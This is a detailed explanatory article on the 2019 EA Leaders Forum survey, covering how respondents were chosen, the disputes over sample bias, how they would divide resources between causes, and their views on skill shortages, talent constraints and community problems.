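# The 2019 EA Leaders Forum survey on effective altruism's priorities

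## How the survey was made and who answered it

The 2019 EA Leaders Forum survey was a questionnaire about how the effective altruism movement should use its money and people. Thirty-three people answered it, nearly all of them staff at organisations in or close to the movement. In its best-known result, respondents on average wanted 54% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist work (work intended chiefly to improve the long-term future), and they put AI first among the causes listed. How much weight to give that figure depends a good deal on who received the questionnaire, and readers began arguing about that as soon as the results came out.

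People in the effective altruism (EA) movement try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. They work on several "cause areas", including global health, farm animal welfare, pandemics and risks from AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and other programmes for the community, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. Since 2016 CEA has held a yearly invitation-only meeting for a few dozen people at the movement's core. According to the EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum* entry, CEA launched it as the Leaders Forum, renamed it the Coordination Forum in 2020, and has called it the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022. CEA staff describe it as a place to share updates, spot problems and get advice, and say they know of no broad decisions about EA that have been made there.

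In 2016 CEA invited about 100 people to the meeting, and 62 came. The agenda had no particular theme. The next year CEA focused the meeting on the state of the movement (community health, strategy, risks to EA's future) and shortened the guest list accordingly. By 2019 the initial guest list had 58 names.

### The sample

CEA and 80,000 Hours compiled the questions, which covered the skills the community lacked, the division of resources between causes, the bottlenecks on the community's impact, and its problems and possible mistakes. CEA emailed the survey to the invitees, and the answers came in around 1 July 2019, almost all before the meeting began. Aaron Gertler (2019) published the results that November in *EA Leaders Forum*, on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. He worked for CEA and was at the meeting, but did not take the survey.

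Of the 56 people who received the questionnaire, 33 (59%) answered. Some of them did not attend the meeting, so the survey covers invitees rather than just attendees. Multiple-choice and numerical questions received an average of 30 answers each, so one respondent who gives a cause 60% instead of 0% raises its average by about two percentage points.

| Organisation | Respondents | What it did |
|---|---|---|
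| Open Philanthropy Project | 6 | Made grants across many causes; a major EA funder |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 4 | Oxford research on the long-term future |
| 80,000 Hours | 3 | Career advice |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 3 | Community building |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | 2 | Research and grants, chiefly on reducing suffering |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2 | Oxford research on which causes matter most |
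| Animal Charity Evaluators | 1 | Recommended animal charities |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 1 | Workshops on reasoning |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 1 | Cambridge research on extinction risks |
| DeepMind | 1 | AI company |
| Effective Giving | 1 | Advice to large donors |
| Good Food Institute | 1 | Promoted alternatives to meat |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 1 | AI safety research |
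| Small organisations, left unnamed | 3 | Naming them might have identified the respondent |
| No EA organisation | 3 | Large donors or advisers to EA organisations |

Six of the 33 respondents came from the two organisations that compiled the questions, and two worked for animal groups. None of the named organisations works only on global poverty, although Open Philanthropy funds a good deal of work on it. Gertler's table lists each respondent under a single employer, though some had ties to several organisations. An organisation may be listed even if its head did not reply.

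Gertler called the data a snapshot of views in a small group with wide networks and long experience, not a consensus or the opinion of every EA leader. He referred readers who wanted a more representative picture to the EA Survey, a separate questionnaire open to the whole community. He suspected that many respondents had answered quickly and intuitively, while others had probably thought about the same questions for years. Some questions were ambiguous, the one about bottlenecks most of all.

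In the comments under the post he went further, saying he would not give much weight to the cause-area numbers. He thought they were useful mainly for ruling out extremes. For instance, a median answer of zero for wild animal welfare would have been informative, because it would have implied that most respondents thought the cause did not matter at all.

His list of weaknesses had a gap, though. He did not explain in the post how CEA had picked the people it asked.

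### How CEA chose the invitees

Max Dalton gave most of that explanation in the comments. He had been CEA's interim director at the time of the meeting and had since become its executive director. Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a longlist with suggestions from some outside advisers. Labenz, Dalton and their colleague Julia Wise then each voted yes, no or maybe on every name, often with comments, and Labenz made the final decision.

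CEA used a loose criterion, preferring people who helped shape the movement's overall direction, whatever cause they favoured, over people who mostly did research within one cause. Gertler gave the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, as an example of what this excluded. Many EA donors support it, but he knew of nobody on its staff with both a strong interest in EA as a movement and some experience building it, and he doubted that its chief executive would get much out of the sessions.

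One commenter still found it odd that DeepMind and the Good Food Institute were represented but GiveDirectly, the Humane League and the Against Malaria Foundation were not. Gertler answered that CEA had invited individuals rather than organisations, and that people from single-cause organisations often had a background in movement building or other causes. One invitee, he said, had run at least three major EA projects in three different areas. Gertler acknowledged that not everyone on the list had such a background.

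Gertler also corrected his description of the meeting's focus. He had first called it "movement building", and a second commenter pointed out that several groups who plainly did that work were absent from the results. After talking to Labenz, Gertler said that he had slightly misread an internal document and that the meeting was about what the movement should prioritise, with growth as only one option. The commenter accepted this as a sensible focus but saw a drawback: a list of the people who shape EA's direction depends far more on whom the list-maker knows than a list of the organisations that recruit people into EA does.

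### The dispute over selection

The same commenter made the most detailed case against the sample. Judging by the respondents' employers, the commenter thought the sample mainly represented longtermist groups, especially those concerned with AI, in two hubs, with about half the respondents in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those shares are about right if one counts only the 27 people at named organisations and treats Oxford and Cambridge as part of London. The sample included no global poverty groups and few animal groups. The commenter argued that a finding that roughly 30% of resources should go to AI means something very different if the survey mostly left out people who favour other causes.

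The commenter said that seven organisations should have been represented: GiveWell (which recommends charities mostly in global health), Charity Entrepreneurship, Vegan Outreach, Rethink Priorities, One for the World, Founders Pledge, and LEAN (a network for local EA groups). Gertler replied that some of these had people on the invitation list who either did not attend or did not fill in the survey. Another reader called this reply highly misleading. Gertler then specified that it was three of the seven, and the reader apologised.

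CEA had invited people from three of the seven organisations and nobody from the other four. This is a partial defence, because it shows that non-response made the sample narrower than CEA's invitation list, which nobody could have known from the post. A commenter from Rethink Charity reported that CEA had left out the whole group, including Rethink Priorities and LEAN, after inviting it in earlier years. Someone who had been invited to the previous year's meeting said much the same of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality with close ties to EA, and had the impression that CEA was inviting fewer organisations than before.

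A different mix of respondents could have changed the survey's main result quite a bit. If ten more people from poverty charities had answered, and each had given longtermist work 20%, the average would have dropped from 54% to about 46%. The commenter who asked about DeepMind doubted that averaging across causes made sense at all, because respondents will tend to want more resources for the causes they work on. Gertler mostly agreed. People may instead take jobs in the causes they already believe matter most, but either way the average depends on who was invited.

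Benjamin Todd (2020), in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, later argued that the people invited resembled the most engaged half of the community.

### The same complaint in 2017

80,000 Hours had run a similar survey two years earlier. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports on 38 people from 17 organisations, most of whom answered at the Leaders Forum in Oakland in August 2017. 80,000 Hours followed up by email with groups that had not come. Its stated aim was to reach at least one person at every organisation with full-time staff whose founders identified strongly with EA. Respondents compared four donation funds. By the median answer, the funds for the long-term future and for the EA community were equally cost-effective, and each was ten times as cost-effective as the fund for animal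 welfare and twenty times as cost-effective as the one for global development.

Jacy Reese had taken that survey and worked at the Sentience Institute, whose work spans animal advocacy and the far future. He sorted the respondents by employer in a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the results. He counted 14 from "meta" organisations (those that build the community or compare causes), 12.5 from far-future ones, 3 from poverty and 1.5 from animals. He wrote that nobody should be surprised that such a group favoured meta and far-future work. He also objected to choosing organisations that EA had founded, arguing that this rule favours the far future because that field is newer, and that it happened to match 80,000 Hours' own view of the causes.

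Rob Wiblin, who had chosen the sample for 80,000 Hours, replied that the article listed the organisations near the top, so readers could judge for themselves. He thought the rule picked out a natural group and that the Against Malaria Foundation fell outside it. He was more worried that GiveWell, which has a huge budget, had cast only one vote and offered no numbers. His two stronger arguments were that the nine respondents whose main work was comparing causes gave much the same answers as everyone else, and that most of the group, Wiblin included, had started out focused on poverty or animals and changed their minds. Loyalty to an employer would not easily explain that change.

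Reese objected that most people will not read to the end and work out the qualifications for themselves, so the writer has to put them up front. He also had a deeper worry about counting opinions at all. If two people favour the far future because both accept the same calculation of how many beings could one day exist, a survey counts the same argument twice. He suggested asking leaders to weigh the arguments instead.

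Two years later, the critic of the 2019 survey quoted Reese's remark about readers to CEA. The Good Food Institute, which Reese had wanted included, was now represented. The published list named nobody from a global poverty organisation in 2019, whereas in 2017 it had included two people from GiveWell and one from Charity Science: Health.

### What CEA would disclose

Readers could not check how far the invitations explained this, because CEA would not publish the list. Gertler declined to answer a commenter who asked about nine organisations by name. Some organisations work mostly outside EA circles, where the movement has a mixed reputation, and may not want a public link to it. If he answered for some organisations and not for others, readers could identify the ones that wanted to stay private.

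The commenter thought this was a poor trade-off, because nearly all nine organisations were openly part of EA, few outsiders read the EA Forum, and being invited to a meeting was not very scandalous. The commenter argued that CEA should either keep such a meeting secret or disclose it fully, and questioned whether the stated reason was the real one. Gertler said it was. He had planned to answer yes or no for each organisation on the list, until one of them asked him not to. He added that several of the nine had "representatives" in a loose sense, because CEA had invited people who worked for them, advised them or sat on their boards.

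A MIRI employee who had not been at the meeting defended the halfway position, arguing that an all-or-nothing rule would probably lead CEA to publish less. The employee added that organisations can reasonably differ in how closely they want to be tied to EA, particularly if its reputation fell. This seems right about names, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a count of invitees by cause, which would have settled much of the argument. Gertler had turned down a similar request for a breakdown of respondents, saying that many worked on several causes and that any division would be subjective.

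Dalton, who had voted on the guest list, conceded more than his colleague had. He thought that CEA's networks and its assumptions about people had probably biased the list. He saw the attendees as people CEA staff thought it useful to bring together for a few days, not as a definitive list of EA's leaders. He therefore thought "Leaders Forum" was probably a bad name, though some colleagues feared that changing it would cause confusion. He also considered the post's title a mistake, because it encouraged readers to shift their views towards those of "EA leaders" despite the caveats in the post.

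He also thought suspicion of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was reasonable, because it had a history of "pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways". His example was the *EA Handbook*, an introduction to the movement that he had published without consulting enough non-longtermist researchers. CEA also admits in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, that the 2018 edition emphasised CEA's own longtermist view.

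Dalton wanted to use methods in future that CEA could not bias, even by accident. CEA might, for example, pay an independent contractor to find and survey everyone who had spent more than two years working full time on comparing causes. He expected this to be difficult, since it is hard to define such work and the contractor would have to search well beyond the usual networks. CEA dropped the word "Leaders" from the forum's name the following year. The meeting remained invitation-only, but by 2023 CEA was telling the community about it in advance and inviting anyone to submit views through a survey (Sophie Thomson, *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, 2023).

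## How respondents would divide resources between causes

The dispute over the guest list mattered most for the question about dividing resources. CEA and 80,000 Hours asked respondents roughly what percentage of the community's resources should go to each of ten areas over the next five years. The question defined those resources as part of Open Philanthropy's funding, whatever other large donors might give, and the skills and influence of roughly the 1,000 most engaged people. Respondents therefore had to give each area a single percentage covering money, working time and influence, without being told how to weigh these against each other. The 2018 survey had a similar question, but its categories were so different that Gertler saw no point in comparing the two years.

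### The averages

Gertler sorted the ten areas into three groups and added up the average answers in each. Longtermist work got 54.3%, near-term work 23.5%, and meta work 20.3%. The remaining 1.9% went to causes that respondents added themselves. He acknowledged that many causes are not strictly near-term or long-term. Someone might well support work on pandemics, for instance, because of the people the next one could kill.

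Commenters quoted several of the averages for single causes, and subtraction gives most of the rest. The entries marked "about" could be off by a point or so.

| Group | Area | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | AI, assuming very capable systems arrive sooner | about 18% |
| Longtermist | AI, assuming they arrive later | about 12% |
| Longtermist | Biosecurity and pandemics | about 9% |
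| Longtermist | Broad longtermist work and other extinction risks, together | about 15% |
| Near-term | Global health and farm animal welfare, together | about 20% |
| Near-term | Wild animal welfare | 3.5% |
| Meta | Community building and research on causes, together | 20.3% |
| Other | Causes that respondents added | 1.9% |

Global health and farm animals received almost equal shares of their combined 20%. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which compares answers from a later meeting with those from 2019, puts the 2019 shares at 10.9% for global health, 9.5% for farm animal welfare and 9.4% for research on causes. Rescaling seems to have slightly inflated these figures, because the 2024 figures also shift in that comparison (global health goes from 15.7% to 16.2%). They are accurate enough to show the causes' relative shares, but not to be added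 to the figures in the table.

AI received the largest share, with its two entries together averaging about 30%, roughly three times the share for global health. Even the entry for shorter timelines was larger than any other single entry. Neither AI entry reached 20% alone, so Gertler could write that no option had averaged 20%.

Listing AI twice may also have raised its total. A respondent who spread the points evenly over the list would have given AI twice as much as biosecurity. Five of the ten entries were longtermist, three were near-term and two were meta, so an even spread would have given those groups 50%, 30% and 20%. The actual averages were not far from that. Respondents did distinguish between causes, since they gave one AI entry about five times as much as wild animals. But the 54% for longtermist causes depends partly on how finely the survey's designers divided each group,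 and the same people might have given a lower figure if the list had included one AI entry and four kinds of global development.

The list had no entry for near-term work outside health and animals. One respondent wrote in 7% for global development and economic growth (as distinct from health), 3% for mental health and 15% for exploring other causes. Another added scientific research and narrower longtermist work, such as preventing futures that contain vast amounts of suffering. Most people probably choose from the options they are given, so 1.9% is likely an underestimate of what respondents would have given to such causes if the survey had listed them.

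According to Gertler, almost all respondents wanted to give something to all three groups. He saw this as one of the more useful results because it let readers check the common belief that EA's leaders cared only about the long-term future, which these answers contradicted.

### Cause X

Respondents also estimated the probability that there is a "Cause X", meaning a cause that deserves over 20% of EA resources but now gets little attention. Across 25 responses, the average estimate was 42.6% and the median 36.5%, with a lower quartile of 20% and an upper quartile of 70%.

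This is a strikingly high number from people who gave about 2% of resources to anything off the list. The two answers are compatible, since nobody can fund a cause that nobody has identified, and respondents did set aside roughly 9% for research on causes. Gertler had described the respondents' overall mood as a wish for more work on established causes and some unease about the standards of work on very speculative ones, though he warned that no single attendee would endorse his summary exactly. One commenter asked how that mood fitted with a high probability of a missing Cause X. The commenter thought that people outside the established organisations, who do not share their blind spots, seemed the right people to look for it through quick and shallow investigations.

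Respondents disagreed about what the question meant, which makes the average hard to interpret:

- One respondent took it to be about hindsight: would the community think, twenty years on, that it should have put 20% of its resources into some neglected cause between 2020 and 2024? The answer was 33%.
- Another said 10%, but mainly because the community was unlikely ever to be sure enough of a new cause to give it that much. This respondent did expect people to find new and effective causes.
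- A third put the chance that such a cause existed at 5%, and the chance of finding it within five years at 2%.
- A fourth said nearly 100% if the question covered narrow bets, such as a technology that happens to pay off soon, and 70% if someone had to be able to foresee the payoff. Political activity and large long-term investment funds were among the examples. Gertler recorded the answer as 70%.

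One person refused to answer because they objected to the name "Cause X".

The most helpful comment was about how to count causes. This respondent thought it more than 70% likely that people would discover new angles within an existing cause, such as making AI go well, that could become fields of their own, but put the chance of discovering another cause as large as the top few at under 25%. Gertler left this answer out of the average because it could stand for several different numbers. Differences in how respondents counted causes may explain much of the spread among the other answers, since people who agree about the world could give very different probabilities if some treat AI as one cause and others treat it as six.

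The same problem affects the 20% threshold. Gertler later decided it was probably too high, because a cause that deserved 20% would outrank every option on the list, and he said he would consider lowering it if CEA repeated the question. His reasoning is correct for the list as printed, but if AI counts as a single cause with about 30%, a Cause X with 20% would come second.

### How far to trust the averages

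The missing replies could have changed the averages a lot. Suppose, as an illustration, that the 23 people who received the survey but did not answer would have given near-term work 50% on average. If all 33 respondents answered this question, adding those 23 answers would raise the near-term average from 23.5% to about 34%. Longtermist work would probably still have come first. For the two to be equal, with meta work held at 20%, the 23 would have had to average about 62% for near-term work and 18% for longtermist work. Some of them may have held such views, but it seems unlikely that the whole group did, given how CEA chose its guests.

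A commenter raised the more basic difficulty that people have many reasons to divide resources between causes even if they think one cause is best. They may dislike risk, or expect each extra dollar in a cause to do less good than the last. They may want to compromise with people who have different values, or to keep the movement welcoming to people with other interests. Each reason leads to a different division, so the commenter did not know what an average of the answers was supposed to mean. Gertler agreed that the averages were not very meaningful.

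This objection is hard to answer. If one respondent gives global health 15% because it saves lives cheaply and another gives it 15% to retain donors, they would react differently to news that bed nets had become more effective. The averages do at least show how the group would have divided the money if each respondent had allocated an equal share.

### The missing baseline

The survey did not tell respondents how the community was already dividing its resources, and Gertler confirmed that the organizers had not tried to estimate this before sending it out. Readers therefore could not tell whether 9% for biosecurity was more or less than its current share, or whether respondents had intended either.

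One commenter asked for an estimate and worked through a few examples. An average of 3.5% for wild animal welfare would mean 35 of the 1,000 most engaged people, plus the accompanying money. Wild Animal Initiative, the main EA group in the field, employed eight people at the time, most of them part-time. Growing from eight to 35 would take large investments and a lot of management, especially if 35 was meant as the average over the five years rather than the final number. By the same calculation, biosecurity would get 90 people and the shorter-timelines AI entry 180. The commenter guessed that meta work, global health and perhaps farm animal welfare would have to shrink to make room.

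Respondents may have ignored all of this and described where they would like the community to end up, not how to get there. If so, the commenter thought the question should have been worded to make that clear. It might be safest to look only at the order of the causes.

The arithmetic also depends on the figure of 1,000 people. Another commenter thought that only 100 to 200 people were doing direct EA work, in which case 3.5% is four to seven people, which would be a cut. Someone replied that the total depends on what counts as direct work, since the staff of CEA, 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell would make up about 100, and adding everyone at the charities GiveWell supports would bring it to 1,000. The survey question referred to the most engaged people, whether or not they worked directly on a cause, so 35 is the better reading. But respondents had no more information than the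 commenters did, and some may well have had the smaller group in mind.

### What the community was actually spending

Benjamin Todd's *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) provides a baseline. He estimated money and people separately for 2019 and warned that all the figures were extremely rough.

For money, he started with Open Philanthropy's grants, which averaged about $260 million a year from 2017 to 2019. He added about $100 million that other donors gave on GiveWell's advice and guessed at the rest. He left out donors who do not give under the banner of effective altruism, including the Gates Foundation. The total was $416 million. For people, he used the 2019 EA Survey, in which respondents rated their own engagement from 1 to 5 and said which causes they were working on. He applied the answers of those who chose 5 to an estimated 2,300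 people. He later noted that this headcount was really for those who chose 4 or 5, although the two groups divided their work between causes in much the same way. To combine money and people, he guessed that a year of work was worth $100,000.

Todd compared the result with the ideal division according to people at the 2020 Coordination Forum, CEA's new name for the meeting. CEA had not officially released the 2020 answers. Todd said they were very similar to the 2019 answers, and he preferred them because their categories matched his better, although a larger share of the people at the 2020 meeting worked for longtermist organisations.

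| Area | Share of money, 2019 | Share of people, 2019 | Combined | Ideal, 2020 forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| AI | 10% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Meta work, including rationality | 6% | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Broad longtermist work | almost none | under 100 people | 1% | 9% |

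The 2020 ideal for animal welfare leaves out wild animals, which were in a category of their own with other small causes.

The commenter who asked for a baseline had correctly guessed that global health had more than its ideal share of resources and that AI had less. Global health had over three times its ideal share, and AI had less than half. Biosecurity's share was about what people at the forum wanted, although it had plenty of money and few people. The commenter had expected meta work to have more than its ideal share, but it had less.

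Todd thought the largest proportional gap was in broad longtermist work, meaning indirect attempts to improve the long-term future, such as improving decision-making in institutions. The median respondent in 2020 wanted to give it 10% of resources. Open Philanthropy did not fund it, and Todd knew of no other EA donor who gave it more than $1 million a year.

### How solid the gaps are

The $100,000 figure has a large effect on these comparisons, and Todd said it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimate argued for something closer to $400,000, saying that the community was short of talent and that at least 20 people doing direct work could have made over $10 million a year if they had earned money to donate instead. Raising the figure from $100,000 to $400,000 cuts funding's share of the community's resources from 64% to 31%, with labour making up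 the rest. Global poverty's share of the total then falls from 30% to about 18%, and meta work's rises to about 28%, which is more than the forum's ideal. Todd said he mostly preferred to look at money and people separately.

The figure for global poverty also includes donors whom the 2019 survey question didn't cover. The question was about Open Philanthropy, other large donors and the most engaged people, but Todd's total includes everyone who gave through GiveWell. He noted that many of those donors would not fund anything else. Some were presumably large donors, but many were not, and no forum could have redirected their money to AI. Without the $100 million given through GiveWell, global poverty's combined share is about 18%, even if a year of labour is valued at $100,000. With both changes it is about 11%, not much above the 9% that people at the forum wanted.

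The evidence for a shortfall in AI is much stronger. AI had 10% of the money and 18% of the people, so its combined share was at most 18%, however much a year of labour is worth. Respondents' ideal share was 28% in 2020 and about 30% in 2019. Whatever else they meant by their percentages, they wanted AI to have a considerably larger share than it had.

Other commenters questioned the counts of people. One thought Todd should halve the labour in meta work, because many of those who listed it were volunteers running local groups part-time. That would cut its combined share to about 12% and nearly double its gap from the ideal. Todd found this reasonable. Another commenter suspected that fewer than 10% of the staff at many of the larger animal charities followed EA material on other subjects, and that even fewer filled in the EA Survey, so the estimate would miss most of the people doing that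 work. Global health has the same problem on a larger scale, because it already has a huge workforce with no connection to EA. That is a decent reason for the community to send it money rather than people.

Todd did not conclude that donors should take money away from global health. That cause was already spending on proven programmes, while the others were still building up and working out what to support. He hoped the others would grow towards their ideal shares without necessarily reducing what global health received. But he did advise people who could work on either global health or another cause, and were unsure which suited them better, to choose the other cause by default. He thought the division of resources should matter much less than personal fit when choosing a career.

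A 2024 commenter on the 80,000 Hours post thought it strange to treat the forum's answers as the target, and suggested that if the community's spending looked nothing like its leaders' ideal, the spending might show what people in EA really valued. There is something to this, since donors commit money while survey respondents only fill in a percentage. But the argument applies better to GiveWell's many donors than to the total, because more than 60% of the money in Todd's estimate came from Open Philanthropy alone.

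## What respondents said about skills, constraints and the community's problems

The percentages did not distinguish between kinds of worker. In another part of the survey, respondents picked up to six types of talent that their own organisation would need more of over the next five years, and up to six that EA as a whole would need.

### Skills in short supply

For EA as a whole, respondents most often named government and policy expertise, then management, then the ability to work out what matters most and set priorities. For their own organisations, they most often named generalist researchers (people who can investigate many subjects), then operations (the administrative work that keeps an organisation running) and management.

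Neil Dullaghan of Rethink Priorities, writing about careers in the 2019 EA Survey, reported some of these results as shares of all answers. On the list for EA as a whole, policy got 12.9% and management 12.3%. On the list for respondents' own organisations, generalist research got 9.4%, operations 8.9% and management 7.8%. Respondents made 351 choices across the two lists, so these shares equal about 22 and 21 mentions on the first list and 17, 16 and 14 on the second. One or two people answering differently could have changed the order at the top of either list.

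Respondents wanted policy expertise for the movement much more than for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the same pattern a year earlier. Of its 37 respondents, most of whom answered at the June 2018 Leaders Forum, 23 named policy experts as a need for EA and only 7 as a need for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted people to join governments, work on policy at outside organisations or found new ones.

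Gertler compared the two years by adding up each skill's mentions on both lists. The largest changes were these:

| Skill | Mentions in 2018 | Change in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 41 | −16 |
| Economists and other quantitative social scientists | 14 | +8 |
| One-on-one social skills and emotional intelligence | 17 | +8 |
| Setting the right priorities | 25 | +6 |
| Movement building | 13 | +6 |
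| Other experts in mathematics or statistics | 11 | −6 |
| Administrators and assistants | 14 | −5 |
| Web development | 6 | −5 |

He first rescaled the 2018 counts by 33/38, because he had 33 respondents in 2019 and took the 2018 number to be 38. That left 308 mentions for 2018 and 351 for 2019, so he multiplied the 2018 counts again by 351/308. Together the two steps cut the 2018 counts by about 1%, which leaves operations at 41. 80,000 Hours gives 37 respondents for 2018, not 38, but this makes no real difference because the second step makes the totals match anyway. The two options added to the 2019 list are a bigger concern. If they account for some of the 351 mentions, the second step makes the 2018 counts slightly too high.

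Most of the changes are too small to mean much. If 33 people each answered both questions and every answer were independent, chance alone would typically move a skill with about 18 mentions by around five from one year to the next. With two dozen skills on the list, a couple of rises of eight are unsurprising. Some respondents were also new, as Gertler pointed out, so a shift might reflect different people rather than changed minds.

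The fall in mentions of operations is harder to dismiss. Gertler suggested the community might have begun to close the gap, but he noticed that respondents still saw more need for operations staff in their own organisations than in EA as a whole. Mentions for respondents' own organisations fell from 20 to about 16, while mentions for EA fell from 21 to about 9. Perhaps respondents believed other organisations had solved a problem that their own still had.

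The 2018 results may also have been unusual. Mentions of operations rose from 23 in 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey to 41 in 2018, then fell to about 25 in 2019. Mentions of movement building fell from 22 to 13, then rose to about 19. In March 2018, three months before that year's survey, 80,000 Hours had published an article calling operations one of EA's biggest bottlenecks, and many respondents had presumably read it.

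One commenter thought the question was too coarse, because management could always be a desperate need and policy a moderate one, yet both could appear in everybody's top six every year. The commenter suggested rating each skill from 0 to 10 and asking separately how much the need would grow.

### Funding, talent and management

Respondents also rated how much funding and talent limited their organisations, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For funding, 1 meant cost was never a practical limit, and 5 meant the organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money. For talent, 1 meant the organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them, and 5 meant it could not get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing good staff.

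In 2018 the averages were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 3.8 and 2.5 on the 2019 scale. Gertler made this adjustment and found that views had changed very little, so the 2019 scores should be close to those figures. A later, much-discussed EA Forum post gave the 2019 scores as 3 for talent and 1 for funding, which cannot be right, because an average of 1 for funding would mean that cost never held back any respondent's organisation. Those figures match the 2017 medians on the old scale, which may explain the mistake.

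Gertler thought the stable scores might mean that established organisations had found money and people about as fast as they needed them. He expected newer and smaller groups to answer differently.

Respondents also described other constraints in their own words. At least 11 of the 17 published answers mention too little capacity to manage, mentor, train or take on new people. One organisation said it could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better, and another did not want to overwhelm its new managers. A few respondents complained of university bureaucracy, and one organisation had frozen hiring because it had no permanent chief executive.

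### The dispute over "talent constrained"

These answers bear on a long-running argument. Since 2015, 80,000 Hours had been telling readers that many important causes were short of talent rather than money, and its surveys seemed to confirm this. In 2017, leaders told 80,000 Hours that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 28% more good, while doubling their quality-adjusted pool of applicants would let them do 49% more. In 2018, the median respondent would have wanted $3 million in compensation for losing a recent senior hire for three years, and $450,000 for a junior one. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely on those sums, but many people understandably concluded that EA organisations were desperate for staff.

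The EA Forum user agent18 argued in *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a post that contained mistaken scores, that EA organisations had plenty of good applicants but lacked the capacity to use them. agent18 counted an organisation as talent constrained only if it was actively hiring and still could not find skilled people. Most of the cases agent18 found did not meet this test. The Effective Altruism Foundation, for example, had 66 applicants for two positions within two weeks and filled both.

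agent18's main example was Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims, according to Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, and Open Philanthropy hired five. It called the available talent strong and its own ability to "assess and deploy" that talent weak. Much of the work was new, so staff had no finished examples to show people and few training materials. In most cases they could not tell who suited the job until about two months into a three-month trial.

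This is good evidence against a general shortage of able people. It is weaker evidence that the right people were easy to find, since Open Philanthropy hired only four of the 12 people who went through the trial (the fifth hire skipped it). Muehlhauser suspected that several of those it turned down could excel there later, which suggests that training was at least part of the problem.

The written answers in the 2019 survey partly support agent18's view. One respondent said their organisation was held back by the need to learn new kinds of work and train people to do it, "much more than the availability of good candidates". But another said their organisation was mainly limited by the number of people who could work out its overall direction, which is a shortage of a very specific kind of talent.

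80,000 Hours had already conceded much of this in late 2018. It said that fields lack specific skills rather than "talent", and that management or a lack of insight into what to do next may limit an organisation. It also explained why a shortage does not make jobs easy to get. If a typical employer accepts 1–10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire still accepts only 3–30%.

Dullaghan's figures fit this narrower claim fairly well. In the EA Survey, 607 people had never worked at an EA organisation but had applied for or planned on a job at one, while 207 currently worked at one, so there was a lot of competition for these jobs. Yet among the 1,206 people who listed their skills, only 76 had at least three years of experience or graduate study in generalist research, and 13 in technical AI safety.

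An 80,000 Hours staff member replied to agent18 that longtermist organisations were the most short of talent, while global health and farm animal groups needed money more. They added that the number of applicants proves little if the best are far better than the rest. agent18 was unconvinced and asked for one clear example, but later wrote that the essay's own meaning of "talent constrained" had been "all over the place".

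The distinction matters to anyone choosing a career. agent18 gave the example of a junior researcher at GiveWell whose work directs $2.4 million to good charities. The researcher can take credit for the full amount if nobody else could have done the job, but for only about $240,000 if the next candidate would have been 10% worse.

People were still arguing years later about whether EA was talent-constrained. SiobhanBall (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, thought it was time to revisit the idea. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, wrote that each new post on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with top credentials. Another contributor asked why, if organisations cannot absorb people, funders do not spend more on middle managers and training.

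### Where the community loses people

The survey's question about bottlenecks dealt with the same shortage from further back. CEA and 80,000 Hours offered respondents five options, which they intended as successive stages of a funnel:

1. reaching more people "of the right kind"
2. interesting those people enough that they come back
3. getting interested people to take moderate action, such as pledging part of their income
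4. turning moderately engaged people into dedicated ones, who might work at an EA organisation or give over $1 million a year
5. increasing the impact of people who are already dedicated.

Choosing an option was supposed to mean that too few people were reaching that stage from the one before. The 2019 questionnaire did not make this explicit, and Gertler was unsure that everyone had understood it. The questionnaire also did not define "the right kind". Someone who wanted more dedicated people might have chosen the fourth option without thinking that too few people were moving on from the previous stage.

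The fourth option also specified how the change would happen, through "better advanced engagement" such as deeper discussion of AI. A commenter suggested that many moderately engaged people were already willing and would fill the jobs if there were ten times as many EA organisations. Gertler agreed that the survey had not covered converting these people by creating more jobs. This is a serious gap, given the dispute over hiring.

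In 2018, respondents ranked the fourth stage as the main bottleneck and the fifth as the second. 80,000 Hours agreed, and had shifted its material towards those two stages over the previous year. Nine people from animal and poverty organisations put more weight on the earlier stages, so the narrow sample matters here too. The 2019 comments were mixed. One respondent was tempted to choose reaching the right people but wanted to fix the later stages first. Another thought poor communication and a lack of managers were driving away people who shared EA's values.

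### Complaints and feared mistakes

Respondents also described what personally bothered them about the community. Gertler found that most answers, including some he could not publish, contained at least one of four complaints:

- people in EA, or the movement as a whole, seemed arrogant or overconfident
- people were rude or socially awkward
- organisations were unprofessional or set poor standards for work–life balance
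- weird ideas took up too much energy or were too visible.

Several respondents criticised behaviour online. One disliked that LessWrong users rewarded people for saying true things tactlessly when they could have said them kindly. Another respondent complained that people were too quick to settle for "pretty good", while another blamed norms of "ruthless utility maximization" for burnout and for driving away people, especially women, who wanted children.

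Questions about problems naturally attract negative answers, but Gertler thought many people at the meeting were cheerful about EA's recent progress. He pointed readers to interviews by his colleague Ben West, who had also asked about the movement's most promising aspects.

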